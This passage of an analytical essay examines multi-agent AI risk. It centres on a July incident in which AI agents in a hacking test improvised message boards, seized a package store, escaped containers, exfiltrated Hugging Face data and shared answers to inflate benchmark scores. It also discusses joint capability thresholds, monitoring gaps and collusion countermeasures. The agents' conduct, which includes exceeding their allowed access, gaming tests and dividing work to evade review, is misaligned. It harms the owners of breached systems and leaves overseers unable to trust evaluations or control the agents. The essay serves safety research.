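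Groups given plain instructions showed synergy, but their members were poorly aligned. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents developed stable, complementary roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that synergy alone did not predict success in these experiments. Groups did better only when their members also aligned with the shared goal.

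Synergy in this sense differs from greater capability, and Riedl states that the study does not try to show that a group outperforms a single agent. A single agent could find any number up to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the remaining range after each answer. In Riedl's preliminary tests, each extra member reduced a group's odds of success by about 8%. A group can therefore show synergy on a task that becomes harder as more agents join.

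A group can also become much more capable without scoring well on this test. In the earlier worked example, 50 agents raised their chance of success from about 5% to 98% by sharing every discovery. Each agent would then hold the same information and predict the group's progress about equally well, so subtracting 50 copies of that information would make S negative.

### From sanctioned teams to improvised groups

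In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agents a common goal and a way to work together. The July agents had separate tasks and had to find one another first. They also had no trusted agent to reject false findings, and any of them could post under another's name. An improvised group might therefore gain less from contact than a sanctioned team.

The lack of a central check may matter less than it seems. Kim and colleagues found that groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. They also estimated that errors grew 17-fold in groups whose members worked separately and about fourfold in groups with a coordinator, but those figures come from an analysis of tokens in the agents' logs. Anthropic's game experiment also suggests that assigned roles add little, and the July agents developed their own roles.

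Equal-budget comparisons help a company decide whether to pay for one agent or several. They are less useful for judging what happens when isolation fails, because the company is already paying for all the agents. In that case, the relevant baseline is the same agents without contact. Of the experiments here, the fraud simulation uses this baseline most directly, and Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities uses a fairly similar one.

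The findings about which types of work benefit from a group probably carry over better than the size of any gain. Agents can divide up a search for credentials and software flaws and easily pass on what they find. The July agents had more trouble when several of them changed the same repository or wrote to the same hacked servers, much like the agents building the game.

The experiments are also much smaller. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to four agents, and Anthropic's largest group had 80, compared with about 1,200 on the July board. Ren and colleagues did increase their simulation from 10 fraudsters and 100 users to 100 fraudsters and 1,000 users. The share of users who lost money was about the same at both sizes (18% and 16.5%), so the larger group did not make each fraudster more effective there.

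None of these studies gives agents separate tasks and full budgets and then compares agents with no contact, agents given a communication channel and agents that have to improvise one. Such a comparison would show how much of a sanctioned team's advantage remains when the agents must organise themselves.

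## What tests of single agents fail to measure

Developers test single agents partly to judge how dangerous a model is. They set a threshold, such as the ability to attack well-defended systems without human help, and add safeguards when a model reaches it. If agents can pool what they find, a group might cross the threshold even if every member stays below it.

### Thresholds and joint capability

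Reid and colleagues call this "joint capability" and credit the warning to a team at Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

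Those agents have different skills, whereas the July agents were mostly copies of one model. But copies can also cross a threshold together. In the earlier example of a task that needs three discoveries, an agent with a 10% chance of making each one had a 0.1% chance of completing the task. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it succeeds half the time. Fifteen of these agents would reach that threshold if they shared their discoveries, since their chance of success would be (1 − 0.9¹⁵)³, or just over 50%.

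Testing one agent for longer could reveal the same danger, so developers need group tests mainly to measure the advantages that extra time can't give a single agent, such as speed or access to several sandboxes.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) states the general point using sets. Let Aᵢ be the set of agent i's capabilities, and let B be a minimal set of capabilities that together lead to something forbidden. A group is unsafe if and only if its members' combined capabilities, A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ, contain at least one such B, which can happen even if no single Aᵢ does. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies this rule to a telephone company's customer service, where a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone but together have a forbidden capability. The rule works only if the developer already knows which combinations are dangerous, but in July, agents found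 new flaws and credentials as they went along.

OpenAI's published frameworks don't clearly commit it to testing groups of agents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts most risks into three tiers. The top tier for hacking covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. The tiers describe what "the model" can do, and none mentions a group of agents.

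This wording doesn't rule out group tests. Many agents can run the same model, so what a thousand copies do together is arguably something the model can do. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, because better tools and methods might reveal more capability. Its separate Preparedness Framework may come closer to covering groups. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, one threshold compares the model's impact to giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant, which implies many copies working at once. But the framework gives no details of the capability tests, including whether those copies could communicate.

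OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its Preparedness Framework. It was responding to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking. The changes it describes concern monitoring, training and security, and don't include a test of what agents can do as a group. OpenAI does plan more evaluations of how agents interact, but their stated purpose is to help agents resist manipulation through unverified channels.

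In July, individual agents found unknown flaws and broke out of their containers, which is already some way towards the top tier for hacking. A good test of one agent might have given enough warning, so the events of July aren't a clear example of a group crossing a threshold that its members were below.

### One discovery, a hundred passes

Sharing answers also changes what a test score means. Suppose 100 agents attempt the same task, and each has a 1% chance of solving it alone. If they work separately, on average one will pass. If they share answers, one solution is enough for everyone, so there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that all 100 pass and a 37% chance that none do.

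When all 100 agents pass, the scorer counts 100 successes, even though the agents have made only one discovery. A tester who assumed the runs were independent would conclude that the model almost certainly solves this task more than 96% of the time, when an agent working alone actually solves it 1% of the time.

Statisticians have a standard correction for results that depend on one another. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' results, n agents provide about as much information as

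n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example, all the agents get the same result, so ρ is 1 and the 100 agents count as one. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce them to about nine. This correction gives a more honest margin of error, but it doesn't fix the score itself. Over many such tests, the sharing agents would still average 63%.

A trick that works on every task would distort a benchmark even more. Wijk and colleagues believe the July agents could have scored perfectly with their computed flags, so one formula could have counted as a solution to all 898 tasks. An isolated agent could also have worked out the formula, so sharing would not be the only cause of this error.

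Scores can also mislead when agents use the intended solution. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents with the same task formed teams to cheat on it or solve it. If one member of a team found the intended solution, the others could copy the attack and capture their own flags through the specified flaw. A judge that checked only how each agent captured its flag would pass them all, but their scores would reflect the team's ability rather than each agent's own.

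Sharing can also make the score too low. An agent that trusted the board's warnings about a judge might have held back a flag that would have passed. So a tester can't correct for sharing by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

Comparisons between models can also be unreliable if agents leave anything behind, like the key material that a different model's agents found in the package store on 19 July. In a scored test, the second model could get credit for the first model's work.

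Testers could rerun a sample of the tasks with a fresh store for each agent. A large fall in the pass rate would suggest that sharing had raised the original score. They could count distinct solutions as well as passes, though two agents can find the same solution independently.

### The warnings of May and June

Reviewers who look at one run at a time can miss a joint effort, because each agent may do only a small part of it. On 12 July, according to OpenAI, some agents copied secret data from Hugging Face's systems and left it in a public place, and other agents later downloaded and decrypted it. The second group's actions would have looked much less serious to a reviewer who did not know about the theft.

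This mattered less in July than it might have, because many agents took plainly dangerous actions and wrote openly about them. More careful agents could divide the work so that no single part looked alarming.

To see the whole effort, a developer has to connect the runs. Tomašev and colleagues propose mapping which agents interact and looking for clusters that suddenly become more capable or gather resources. Reid and colleagues point out that the infrastructure for this doesn't exist in open environments, where agents belong to many owners. But OpenAI ran both the July agents and the package store, so it was in a much better position to connect their runs.

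OpenAI's staff had already seen some of the joint activity. Around 26 May, a team noticed an agent using the first message board and cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did about this.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the research network for ways into other machines. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that its agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store on 26 June, and they kept using those rights until the store failed on 4 July.

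Testing resumed on 7 July, after staff discovered the takeover and replaced the store. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the hack. But OpenAI had evidence of an improvised message board nearly eight weeks before it realised this.

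The June decision is easier to understand given that scanning a network may not look very strange in a test of hacking skill. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Still, the staff had correctly identified the board and its use as a route to other systems, so they needed a better rule for what to do next more than they needed another alarm.

OpenAI has since changed that rule. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also writing a protocol that lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a behaviour staff may have to escalate. If the June alert had counted as serious enough, the new rule would probably have stopped the test. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

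### Security, causes and useful teams

OpenAI says that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic" but can create risk. It wants to keep its official collaboration tool and make improvised channels harder to build and less attractive. It is moving risky work into stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls, and isolating or replacing the services that agents share. It is also training models to avoid unauthorised actions and setting limits on misbehaviour during training, beyond which it will intervene.

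These measures delay training and add to computing costs. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

Outside researchers have focused more on why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sees similar behaviour at several developers as a sign that the problem is hard to fix. If they are right, better security alone will not prevent a recurrence, because it removes one opportunity but not the agents' tendency to look for others.

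The message board returned soon after OpenAI's repairs in early July, which supports this view. But after the repairs, all the agents could still write to a shared store, so the board's return is better evidence against fixing individual flaws than against isolating the agents thoroughly.

Agents are hard to isolate thoroughly because two of them can exchange messages through almost any service that one can change and the other can read. Training, meanwhile, may teach agents to hide their communication. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists this kind of adaptation among the unsolved problems of preventing collusion. OpenAI plans to use both isolation and training, so the disagreement is largely about how much to rely on each and whether outsiders should check the results.

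Banning all communication would be simpler, but it would give up the benefits of teams, which can be considerable when agents can divide up the work. Idowu and colleagues warn that overly strict penalties could make agents too cautious to cooperate when they should. They cite a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any direct agreement. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated this. Measuring a price is easy compared with telling whether a message is useful teamwork or part of an attack.

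Idowu and colleagues also suggest rewarding the first agent that reports a collusive plan, as competition authorities do with companies that confess to price-fixing. None of the July agents tried to warn a person, but a developer could at least give agents a way to report such plans. It is less clear that a reward would work on agents that help one another without any obvious benefit to themselves.

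Another objection is that nobody can test every possible group. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 1,520 skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, and found 651 that passed its safety check individually. These form 211,575 pairs. A computer could check every pair because the check compared only what each skill appeared able to do. Running agents to test each pair would take far more work, and the same skills form about 46 million groups of three.

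This objection is strong for agents with different skills and owners, but much weaker for copies of one model. The copies start out the same, so a developer can test groups of different sizes without testing every combination of agents. In the three-discovery example, tests with 1, 10 and 100 agents would give success rates of 0.1%, 28% and more than 99.9%, which would be enough to reveal the danger. Real agents would also differ in their tasks and tools, so a developer would have to choose a few realistic arrangements to test and might miss others.

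A developer may not need to run the agents to check for combinations of capabilities it already knows are dangerous. *Safety is Non-Compositional* shows that a computer can quickly check any group's capabilities against a complete list of dangerous combinations. Compiling the list is the difficult part. A live test could reveal combinations that nobody had thought of, but a live test of group hacking would deliberately recreate much of what happened by accident in July, so the developer would need reliable isolation first.
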